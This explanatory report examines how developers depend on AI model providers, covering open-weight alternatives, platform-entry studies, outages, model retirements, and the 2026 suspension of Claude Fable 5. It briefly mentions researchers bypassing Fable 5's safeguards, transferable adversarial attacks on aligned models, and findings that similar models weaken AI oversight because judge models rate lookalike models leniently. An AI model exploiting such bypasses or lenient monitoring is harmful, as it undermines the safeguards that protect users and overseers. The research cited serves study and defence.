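Developers can leave their provider for an open-weight model without needing another provider's permission. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed models, so Grogan's claim that they have caught up holds only for work that doesn't need the latest abilities.

Those months matter more for some products than for others. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and many companies evidently think the newest model is worth its price for difficult programming. Customer service's share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks this kind of work suits cheaper, faster models. The lamp-shop firm could probably leave its provider more easily than a company selling a coding agent could.

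The average open model costs about $0.13 per million tokens and the average closed one about $0.70, according to the Menlo figures that 岳 reports. Open models process 19% of tokens, which at those prices should come to 19 × 0.13 / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70), or about 4% of spending, and Menlo found the same share. A year earlier, open models had 11% of tokens but 6% of spending, so they've gained users while their prices fell.

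A small firm may not save enough by switching to an open model to cover the cost of the move. If the lamp-shop firm uses 10 billion tokens a month, it would pay $7,000 for an average closed model and $1,300 for an average open one. If switching costs $30,000 in engineering, the firm needs more than five months to recover that, and by then it may want a newer model. A company that uses a hundred times as many tokens would recover the same cost in under two days. Individual models can also differ greatly from these averages, and a weaker model may need more tokens, or more attempts, to do the same job.

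Enterprise adoption of open-weight models may be speeding up. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports an index from the data company Databricks in which these models' share of enterprise tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The index presumably covers traffic on Databricks' own platform, where a few large customers could account for much of the change.

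An open-weight model also solves part of the failover problem. Several companies can host the same weights, so a developer that loses one host can send its requests to the same model at another. The developer's instructions should mostly still work, though the new host may use different settings or filters. This protects the developer from a single provider's decisions more than a closed model can.

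### Do open-weight models add new suppliers?

An individual developer can reduce its dependence on one provider by keeping a second model as a backup. A firm that rents Claude and keeps Moonshot's Kimi in reserve has models from two companies in two countries, and Anthropic can't cut off its access to Kimi.

Across the market, the gain is smaller. Kimi receives 61% of American enterprises' spending on open models, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Zhipu's GLM with 11%, Meta's Llama with 7% and Alibaba's Qwen with 3%. The HHI of those shares is about 4,125, slightly higher than for API spending as a whole. If developers chose their backups in the same proportions, three in five would turn to Kimi when Claude failed.

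Open models available for download are less varied than their huge number suggests. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They identified 2,975 models that the applications used, then followed the records of which models had been fine-tuned (trained further) from which. Of the 109,211 models this led them to, 90.1% descended from 161 originals, and one chain of descent was 40 models deep.

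The 161 originals are the ones with the largest families, each with more than 100 models in a single generation, so it isn't surprising that most models descend from them. The study also counts models rather than how much they are used, includes image generators, and relies on uploaders' descriptions of their models' origins. A supply of 161 originals would be very diverse if developers used them equally, but Menlo's spending shares show that American companies use them far from equally.

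Fine-tuned versions could in principle differ enough from their originals to count as separate models, but few companies make their own. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers train models further, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those rely on outside partners to do it, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Cursor, one of the few companies with its own version, built it on a Chinese open model, and the American company Fireworks supplied the computing infrastructure. This makes Cursor less dependent on Anthropic, but it now also depends on the Chinese model's developer and Fireworks.

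Many companies would struggle to say how diverse their suppliers are. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of the enterprises that answered didn't know or weren't sure which of their models were open-weight.

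## What studies of app stores and online marketplaces show about platform entry

There is little systematic evidence yet on what happens to downstream developers such as Cursor when their provider competes with them, but economists have long studied similar cases in app stores and on Amazon. They have looked at which markets platform owners enter, whether the firms already there then put less work into their products, and whether newcomers stay away.

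Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how the affected products changed after the platform owner entered their market, then subtracts the change over the same period in similar products whose markets it did not enter. If affected apps went from ten updates a year to nine while the comparison apps went from ten to eleven, the estimated effect is a loss of two updates a year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which products the researchers choose for comparison.

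### Which markets do platform owners enter?

Amazon tends to start selling products that are already successful for outside sellers. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked 163,853 products in electronics, household goods, toys and sports equipment that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon itself was selling 4,852 of them, or 3%, and it had favoured those with higher sales and better reviews.

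Amazon was less likely to enter if a product took a lot of effort to sell. Zhu and Liu measured this effort by counting how many customer questions the sellers answered each month. If Amazon took over such a product, it would have to learn enough to answer the questions itself.

After Amazon began offering the same products as sellers on its site, those sellers did less to expand there. Buyers benefited from lower shipping costs, and demand for the products rose.

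The finding about sellers is harder to establish than the one about Amazon's choices. Suppose a toy usually sells 100 units a month but sells 300 in June. If Amazon starts selling the toy because of that month, sales will probably fall back towards 100 anyway, and the outside seller may lose interest whether or not Amazon arrives. Zhu and Liu therefore compared products Amazon began selling with products it didn't, but which had looked about equally likely to attract it. This removes much of the problem but perhaps not all, because Amazon could see each product's full sales history and the researchers had only one earlier snapshot.

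Other platform owners choose differently. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) cites research finding that Apple tends to add iPhone features in categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant apps. Intel has mostly avoided competing with companies that build devices around its chips, according to earlier fieldwork that Zhu and Liu discuss. Those companies have to invest a lot before they can sell anything, and would invest less if they expected Intel to enter their market.

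A model provider could have reasons to behave like either Amazon or Intel. A simple chat assistant costs little to build on an API, so a provider that copies one won't discourage much investment. A product for hospital pharmacists may take years of specialist work, so a provider that wants such products to exist has more reason to stay out of that market.

### Do established developers put in less work?

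The effect of Google's launches on Android developers is hard to study because Google may choose markets according to how the existing apps are doing. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, avoided this problem by using Apple's launches as a warning of Google's. They found 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple began to compete with outside developers on its own devices. Google entered the same area on Android in 84% of these cases, usually after Apple. So when Apple launched something that Google didn't yet offer, Android developers in that area had good reason to expect Google to compete with them too.

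Wen and Zhu studied three of these launches: a flashlight, a podcast app and Guided Access, which locks a device to a single app. They compared the threatened Android apps with apps in the same category whose developers weren't under threat. Developers updated the threatened apps 5.1% less and raised their prices by 1.8%. But they stayed on Android, where they updated their other apps 4% more and launched 3% to 10% more new ones.

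Developers of popular apps instead updated their threatened apps 7.8% more and their other apps 15% more. Wen and Zhu suggest that a developer with many users can hope to compete strongly if Google stays out, or to sell the company if Google enters.

*How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (Wen and Zhu, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also found that developers cut their updates to the affected apps further after Google entered.

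This may not hurt users. Many Android apps already offered much the same features, and Wen and Zhu think the threat of entry may have saved developers some redundant work. They call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

The opposite happened with photography apps after Google released Google Photos, a free app for organising, editing and sharing pictures, on 28 May 2015 without announcing it in advance. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) studied 6,620 apps and estimated that Google's entry made major updates to the affected apps 9.6% more likely. In their 2016 working paper, they counted an update as major if its release notes described new features, functions or content. The working paper used data from only three months before and after the launch, so it can't show whether the extra effort lasted.

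Foerderer and colleagues found better support for what they call attention spillover than for the idea that photography developers were racing to keep up with Google. Google Photos got people interested in photography apps generally, which brought other developers new users and more feedback. Larger and more diversified developers responded most.

### Developers who can leave and developers who can't

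In September 2017 Apple added Files, an app for finding and organising documents, to the iPhone's operating system. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024), in *Competing with the platform*, identified the 100 apps most similar to Files and compared them with matched apps from the same category, Utilities. They split the developers into those who sold only through Apple's store and those who also sold through Google's.

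Developers who sold only through Apple updated their affected apps 126% more often, going from about one update a year to about two. They were also more likely to keep their other iPhone apps available.

Developers who sold through both stores were 14% less likely to keep an affected app available on the iPhone, and about 10% less likely to keep their other iPhone apps available. On Google Play, they updated their apps 83% more. One of them told the researchers, "I can't compete with Apple." Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi couldn't interview developers who sold only through Apple, so their explanation of why that group worked harder relies on theory. They argue that these developers had invested too much in Apple's system to move, since Android apps require different programming skills.

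Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi also examined app launches by Microsoft and SanDisk in Apple's store and found no meaningful response from developers. This suggests that developers were reacting to Apple's power over the store, not just to the arrival of a large competitor.

Moving an AI product to another model is probably easier than rewriting an iPhone app for Android, even if it often takes weeks. More AI developers might therefore behave like the app developers who already used both stores, but the 83% is not a forecast.

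### Newcomers and prices

Developers call it "Sherlocking" when Apple copies their product, because Apple once put the features of an outside search app called Watson into its own program, Sherlock. Leyden's February 2026 draft covers 23 cases of Apple entering developers' markets between March 2016 and September 2021. In 14 of them Apple released a separate app, such as Translate or Measure. In the other nine it built features into the operating system, where every user has them and can't remove them.

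Leyden used a language model to find apps whose descriptions resembled those of Apple's products, then compared the ones in Apple's store with the ones on Google Play. After Apple's entry, about 23% fewer new apps appeared than the comparison implied, while existing apps were no more likely to leave. In Leyden's July 2026 revision, which covers 22 entries, the reduction is about 22%. Both figures are averages, and the change was not statistically significant in seven of the 23 markets in the February draft.

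The average price of existing apps rose by $0.37, mainly because free apps began to charge. The rise was $0.65 where Apple had built features into the operating system and $0.04 where it had released a separate app. Leyden's explanation is that outside developers can't compete with a feature already on every phone unless they change their business model. But the effect on price wasn't significant in about three-quarters of the markets.

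The $0.65 figure may partly reflect a change in the data. Leyden's appendix covers eight markets that Apple entered between March 2016 and September 2017, and every app in them was recorded as free before Apple's entry. In the five markets Apple entered in 2016, every app was still recorded as free nine months later. In the three it entered in September 2017, between 45% and 69% of the monthly records after entry show a price. Apple entered all three with built-in features, and these markets account for more than 90% of the raw increase in average price across the 23 markets.

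A change in how the data company recorded prices seems at least as likely an explanation as hundreds of developers starting to charge within a few months of one another. The comparison with Google Play would cancel out a change that affected both stores equally, but not one that mainly affected Apple's. The fall in new apps is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on price records.

*Effects of Platforms' Entry into Own Marketplace* (Jamison, Tecza and Wang, 2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion about Apple. The study covered 30 Apple apps and 114 Google apps, and treated all outside apps in the same store category as affected. After an Apple launch, worldwide downloads in the category rose by 7%, though the change in American downloads wasn't significant. Developers also released slightly more updates, and about 20 more apps entered the category. After a Google launch,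 the more popular apps in the category lost 5% of their active users, but nothing else changed significantly.

These categories are very broad. Apple has only 25 of them, and its podcast app belongs to Entertainment. Suppose developers normally release 200 new entertainment apps a month, ten of them for podcasts. If Apple's launch reduces new podcast apps to eight a month while the other 190 rise to 210 for unrelated reasons, the category's monthly total rises by 18 even though Apple has deterred a fifth of its new direct competitors. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Leyden, who compared only apps with similar descriptions.

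### Why do the results differ?

The studies disagree most clearly about updates, which nearly all of them use to measure how much work developers put in.

| Study | Event | Comparison group | Change in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Zhu | Threat of entry by Google in three areas | Unthreatened developers' apps in the same category | Down 5.1% |
| Foerderer and colleagues | Google Photos | Similar apps that the launch didn't affect | Major updates 9.6% more likely |
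| Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi | Apple's Files | Matched apps in the same category | Up 126% for developers on one store; no clear change for those on both |
| Leyden | 23 Apple entries | Similar apps on Google Play | Up about 6%, but only weakly significant |
| Jamison and colleagues | 30 Apple apps | Apps in other categories | Up slightly |
| Jamison and colleagues | 114 Google apps | Apps in other categories | No clear change |

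Part of the difference is that a threat of entry gives developers a reason to hold back but brings them no new customers, because the platform owner hasn't released anything yet. Google Photos, by contrast, launched without warning and immediately drew attention to photography apps. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wen and Zhu found in their earlier paper that updates fell further after Google entered.

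The type of product probably matters too. Once every phone has a flashlight, an outside developer can't add much to it. But a photography app can still specialise in portraits, collages or old film effects, and some people who try Google Photos will want more than it offers. Jamison and colleagues also suspect that Wen and Zhu disagree with Foerderer and colleagues because they studied different apps.

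Within a single market, the effect of a platform owner's entry can depend on how similar an app is to the owner's product. In Leyden's data, apps moderately similar to Apple's gained user ratings faster after Apple entered, which suggests growing demand. The estimates for the most similar apps are negative but imprecise. A developer may benefit from the attention Apple brings to a category as long as its app does something noticeably different.

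The choice of comparison group can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose Google's launch leads photography developers to update their apps 10% more, except for its closest rivals, who are discouraged and update theirs only 5% more. The closest rivals' updates would then show a 5% increase relative to those of unaffected game developers, but a decrease of about 5% relative to those of other photography developers. Wen and Zhu compared apps within categories, so their method would miss any boost that a whole category received. Foerderer and colleagues used the store's categories to separate affected apps from unaffected ones, so their method would detect such a boost.

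### Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code is a separate product that programmers have to choose, so it is more like Apple's Translate app than a feature built into the iPhone. If OpenAI added a customer-service assistant to every ChatGPT account, that would be closer to a built-in feature. The app-store results suggest that outside developers should find built-in features harder to compete with, though the best evidence for this is the doubtful price data.

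Cursor has behaved rather like the developers of popular apps in Wen and Zhu's study. It kept competing after Anthropic launched Claude Code, built its own model, and in 2026 sold itself to SpaceX, which owns xAI. The sale gave Cursor a parent company that trains its own models, but Cursor lost its supply from OpenAI as a result.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody can tell how much of Cursor's behaviour was a response to Claude Code, because nobody can observe what Cursor would have done if its supplier had stayed out of the market. OpenAI also sold a competing coding tool, and demand for such tools was growing quickly. Cursor might have built its own model just to save money, and SpaceX might have wanted the company anyway.

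The most relevant market-share figures are for models rather than coding tools. In Menlo's surveys, Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40% to 55%. Programmers are probably the biggest customers in that market, but the rise doesn't show that Claude Code took them from Cursor.

Anthropic's measured share of API spending could fall even as Claude Code wins customers from Cursor. Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $40 a month, and Cursor spends $25 of that on Claude. If she switches to a $40 Claude Code subscription, Anthropic earns $15 more. But if the survey doesn't count subscriptions as API spending, Anthropic's API revenue appears to fall by $25.

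Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX fell after Anthropic added legal and financial tools, which is some evidence that investors take the threat of entry by model providers seriously. The fall doesn't show whether either company then spent more or less on its own products.

### Businesses built on OpenAI

Nzembayie and Urbano, in *Generative AI platforms as institutional catalysts of digital entrepreneurship*, studied the businesses that grew up around OpenAI between 2020 and 2025, using archival documents, maps of how events unfolded, and sentiment analysis. They mainly argue that AI startups depend on the platform for what their products can do, not just for access to customers. OpenAI's safety policies determine what a startup can build, and its prices and usage limits affect whether the startup can make money.

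A new model can also make a startup's product better or worse without any work by the startup, or the startup may have to work for weeks just to keep the product behaving as it did before. This makes it risky to apply the update studies directly to AI, because an app update normally means that the developer did something to the product.

In Nzembayie and Urbano's account, cheap access to powerful models first leads to a rush of new businesses. These businesses then accumulate prompts, tests, monitoring systems and compliance documents that fit one provider, which makes leaving harder. Adopting the provider's own safety tools can help a startup win large customers more quickly, but it also ties the startup to the provider's policy categories, logging system and timetable for retiring features.

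Careful developers may therefore become more dependent than careless ones. If the lamp-shop firm organises its safety tests around OpenAI's moderation categories, it will have to redo some of them before it can move to Google, while a competitor that never ran any tests could move without that work.

Nzembayie and Urbano describe GPT-5's release as the point where enthusiasm for OpenAI's platform turned into a crisis. They blame OpenAI for taking away choices that people relied on, and say a loss of trust followed. Sentiment analysis can show that people were angry, but not whether developers tested their products less or moved them elsewhere.

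The study also has no comparison group. It covers businesses that couldn't survive without the platform and couldn't realistically use several providers in the time available, so it can describe how such dependence develops but not how common it is among AI companies.

### From app updates to safety work

These studies measured outcomes such as updates, prices, downloads and new products, but none measured safety. Using them to argue that platform entry makes AI products less safe requires several more steps, most of which are conjecture.

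| Step | In app stores and on Amazon | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invest less in threatened products | Evidence, but mixed | Conjecture |
| They cut safety work as well as features | No evidence | Conjecture |
| They move effort to other products | Evidence from Android | Conjecture, including any effect on safety |
| Fewer newcomers enter | Evidence, but mixed | Conjecture, including any effect on safety |
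| They spread across platforms | Evidence for developers already on two | Conjecture, including any effect on safety |

The first step is most plausible for small developers whose products closely resemble the provider's own. The firm behind the lamp-shop assistant is a better example than Cursor, which was large enough to fight back or find a buyer. If the firm's provider launched a customer-service assistant, the firm might well decide that improving its own was no longer worth the money.

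Nobody knows how much of that reduction would come out of safety work. Suppose the firm spends 100 working days a year on its assistant, including 20 on safety tests, and cuts the total by 5.1%, the same percentage by which the average developer in Wen and Zhu's study cut updates. If it spreads the cut evenly, it loses about one day of testing. If it takes the whole cut from testing, because shops notice a missing feature sooner than a missing test, it loses about five of the 20 days. If its contracts with the shops require the tests, it may not lose any.

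The app studies do not distinguish between these cases. An update may add a feature, fix a crash or close a security hole, and most of the studies count all of these equally. Foerderer and colleagues counted major updates, but as a measure of new features and content, which have little to do with safety.

Developers who shift their effort to new products might make those products safer and their old ones more dangerous. The lamp-shop firm could apply what it learned about electrical faults to a new assistant for furniture shops. The old assistant would keep answering questions, perhaps with nobody reading the complaints. The developers who gave up on their iPhone apps after Apple launched Files often withdrew them altogether. Withdrawing a product that gives safety advice may be better than leaving it online and neglecting it.

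If fewer newcomers enter, more people will presumably use the provider's own product. The provider knows its model better than any customer does and can monitor the whole product, so its version may well be safer than what a newcomer would have built. But any flaw in it would then affect more people. The 22% or 23% reduction in new apps doesn't help determine which effect is larger.

Using several providers involves a similar trade-off. A developer that prepares a backup model has to test both models, and if it still has only 20 days a year for safety tests, each model gets ten. The developers who moved their effort to Google Play were giving up on some of their iPhone apps rather than adding a backup of this kind.

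The threat of entry might also make some developers do more safety work. Amazon tended to avoid products that took a lot of effort to sell, and a model provider may likewise avoid markets that require tedious specialist testing. A company that has spent two years checking an assistant's answers with hospital pharmacists has done work the provider can't copy in a week. This is also conjecture, but about as well supported as the claim that entry reduces safety work.

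Researchers could test this directly by comparing AI products in a market that a provider has entered with similar products in one it has not entered. They could ask every product the same few hundred dangerous questions each month, before and after the provider's launch, without the developers' cooperation. They would also have to ask the underlying models the same questions, because otherwise they might credit a developer with an improvement that came from its provider.

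## Outages, withdrawn models and failures that rivals share

A provider can disrupt its customers' products without competing with them. Its servers can break down, it can retire an old model on schedule, or a government can order it to withdraw a new one overnight. The usual advice is to keep a second provider ready. That helps only if the second provider is still running when the first one stops, and if its model is safe in a product that the developer built and tested with the first provider's model.

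### Counting bad days

Much of the public evidence on AI outages comes from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla, which runs the site, analysed 3.72 million American reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two cloud companies, filed over the 471 days from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla counted a day as highly disrupted if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

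The four AI services had six highly disrupted days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. On this measure, Claude was highly disrupted on 43% of days that quarter.

That probably exaggerates how bad Claude had become, because Ookla took the median over all 471 days, and Claude attracted almost no reports for about the first 195, until mid-July 2025. The median is the 236th-quietest day, so if all those early days were quieter than the later ones, it falls among the quietest 15% of the later days. If that median were 100 reports, the threshold would be 1,000. By March 2026 an ordinary day might have brought 500 reports just because Claude had more users, so a day only twice as bad as usual would have counted. ChatGPT's median was lower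 in April 2026 than a year earlier, so a day for ChatGPT still had to be roughly ten times as bad as usual to count.

Even so, some of the rise is probably real. Reports about Claude nearly tripled between February and March 2026, and its number of users is unlikely to have grown that much in a month.

The number of reports also depends on who files them. ChatGPT had four of the five largest days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, partly because so many people use it. Someone whose own internet connection has failed may report a problem with ChatGPT, while a company whose software is getting errors from an API presumably contacts the provider instead. Hardly anyone files a report when a model responds promptly but gives bad answers.

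Total downtime looks much less alarming. Notebookcheck put it at roughly eight and 13 hours over 90 days for two of the big services, or about 0.4% and 0.6% of the time. Both measures can be right, because 13 hours of downtime could consist of 39 failures of 20 minutes each, almost one every other day. A shop assistant can probably cope with a 20-minute outage, but an AI agent halfway through a long task may lose its work.

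Cloud companies cause some of these failures. Ookla's analysis includes a fault in an Amazon database service on 20 October 2025 and another in Microsoft's Front Door, which directs internet traffic, on 29 October. Both faults affected people using AI. A developer can therefore lose both its product and its backup even if no model provider has made a mistake.

### Retirements with notice

Developers have much longer to prepare when a provider retires an old model. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It gave about ten weeks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about six months for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.5 Preview, which it had released less than two months earlier. After the deadline, requests to the old model return an error.

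People who use a provider's own app may get no notice before it withdraws a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then brought it back for paying users after users protested. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API the whole time.

Sixty days is enough for most developers but may be too short for a bank, or for the companies in Marshall's survey that needed more than a month of engineering. The work also recurs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired about 16 months after its release, so a product that uses three models with similar lifespans has to replace one about every five months.

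Retiring a model breaks the same things as any other change of model, such as instructions and output formats, but it also stops firms from testing the old model. If a shopper complains in November about advice that the lamp-shop assistant gave in September, and the provider retired the model in October, the firm can read its logs but can't repeat the question many times to see whether the answer was a fluke. It also can't test the old model for a danger it has only just thought of, so it may never know whether the replacement is better or worse in that respect. Saving the old model's answers to a large set of test questions before the retirement date would help a little.

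Retiring a model can make products safer, though. Some developers would keep using a flawed old snapshot for years if they could. A retirement deadline makes them switch to a newer model, which may have better safeguards, but it also encourages them to rush their tests of the new model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare when the US government ordered the company to cut off access in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including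 its own foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check people's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the directive the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

The government gave national security as its reason. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. They had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The letter contained no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

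Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested other models and reported that all of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

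Outsiders disagreed about who was to blame. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Others said Anthropic had kept advertising how dangerous its model was and should have expected the government to believe it.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8. A developer whose product had stopped could probably get it running again within minutes by switching its requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The damage was also limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies could have built and tested a product around it. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have been far more disruptive.

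Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers switched to Opus 4.8, moved to another provider or waited. Customers who bought Claude through a cloud company also lost the models. They may have waited longer to get them back, because Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July but promised only to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

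A second American provider would have helped less than a developer might expect. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to customers that the government had vetted, so a European firm that had lost Anthropic's newest model probably couldn't get OpenAI's either. Older models from both companies still worked. But government involvement limited access to both of the newest models. This shared risk is unrelated to servers or training, and a developer won't see it by comparing providers' outage records.

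The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks one, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

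A developer therefore got back a somewhat different system under the same name. If a coding agent makes 50 requests per task and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, then about 39% of tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) will include at least one step by Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it will keep reducing false alarms, but a developer who tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have had good reason to test it again in July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, similarly warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal after 19 days.

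Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a safeguard bypass is. The draft scores how much new ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily someone could find the method. If governments used a scale like this, developers could guess which discoveries might lead to a model's withdrawal, which they had no basis for doing in June.

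### The morning of 3 September

Less than three months later, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it's unusual for all three to go down at once. The table combines times and explanations from Notebookcheck, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

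| Service | What failed | When (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Website, API, Claude Code and Cowork | 13:26 to 16:16, after a shorter failure of one model | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Grok | API, website, apps and Grok on X | About three and a half hours | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
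| Gemini | About 500 user reports, against a peak of over 35,000 for ChatGPT | No official incident | None |

The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a common cause. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI, which apologised to its "impacted compute partners", as Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use the entire capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to *Colossus 1*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres.

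A week after the outage, 杨 wrote in a Chinese report, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, that construction work had hit a power line and that SpaceX had described knock-on effects on Anthropic and Google. But Anthropic's explanation didn't mention Memphis, and on 4 September Xinhua wrote that public information hadn't confirmed a common cause. The effect on Google is also unclear, since Google announced no outage of Gemini.

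There is less reason to connect ChatGPT's failure with the other two. OpenAI blamed a routing error, although the failure began 77 minutes after Claude's main outage, which would fit a surge of users arriving from Claude. Trout and colleagues worry about this kind of overload in their insurance report. The two failures could also quite plausibly have fallen on the same day by coincidence. In early 2026, by Ookla's measure, a bad day for ChatGPT had a 43% chance of also being a bad day for Claude even if the two were unrelated. A coincidence within the same hour is much less likely.

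Whether a second provider helped that morning depended on which one a developer had chosen. A product that ran on Claude and switched to Grok would probably have stayed down, because both companies' APIs were affected. OpenAI's incident covered parts of ChatGPT and Codex, so a product that switched to OpenAI's API may have kept working. Gemini would probably have been a good backup too.

The lamp-shop firm could hardly have known this in advance. Claude and Grok come from competing companies, their models are trained separately, and the HHI treats them as separate suppliers. The firm would have had to follow its providers' data-centre deals to see that they might fail together. 杨 also reports insiders' accounts that SpaceX's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the spare equipment that large cloud companies install, so one fault could stop a whole cluster. New managers are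 now adding backup power and cooling, which slows the work somewhat.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models can have the same weakness even when they don't depend on the same building, power line or government. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

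Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Developers mostly choose their backups from among the best models, so a backup is likely to share many of the main model's errors.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Suppose a bank puts every question to two models, each wrong 10% of the time, and sends any disagreement to a person. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those, about 0.3% of all questions go wrong without anyone noticing. But if the models tend to be wrong on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 5%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the figure rises to 3%.

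Measuring this kind of similarity is harder than it looks, because accurate models agree a lot just by being right. Two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of questions even if they never make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

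Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For accuracies *a* and *b* and questions with *k* options, it is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1). If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.4. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

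Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A developer that uses one company's model to check the safety of answers from another company's model may therefore get lenient ratings.

Mistakes in the tests' answer keys could account for some of this. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, two perfect models will appear to make identical mistakes on those questions. As models improve on the other questions, the faulty ones make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Faulty answer keys probably don't explain the whole pattern, but they would push the results in the direction that both papers report.

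Both papers also mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, on models older than those now on sale, and unsafe behaviour may spread differently. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested whether attacks developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded on 66% of test requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% of those to Claude 2. So an attack can carry over from one company's model to another's, but companies' safeguards can differ greatly.

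Similarity between models is an advantage when a developer switches to a backup during an outage. The backup needs to be good, and the developer's instructions are more likely to work if the two models behave alike. Similarity is a problem when the developer switches because the first model has a flaw. If the lamp-shop firm leaves its provider over bad electrical advice, a rival model that learned from much of the same text may give the same advice.

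### What happens to the safeguards during failover

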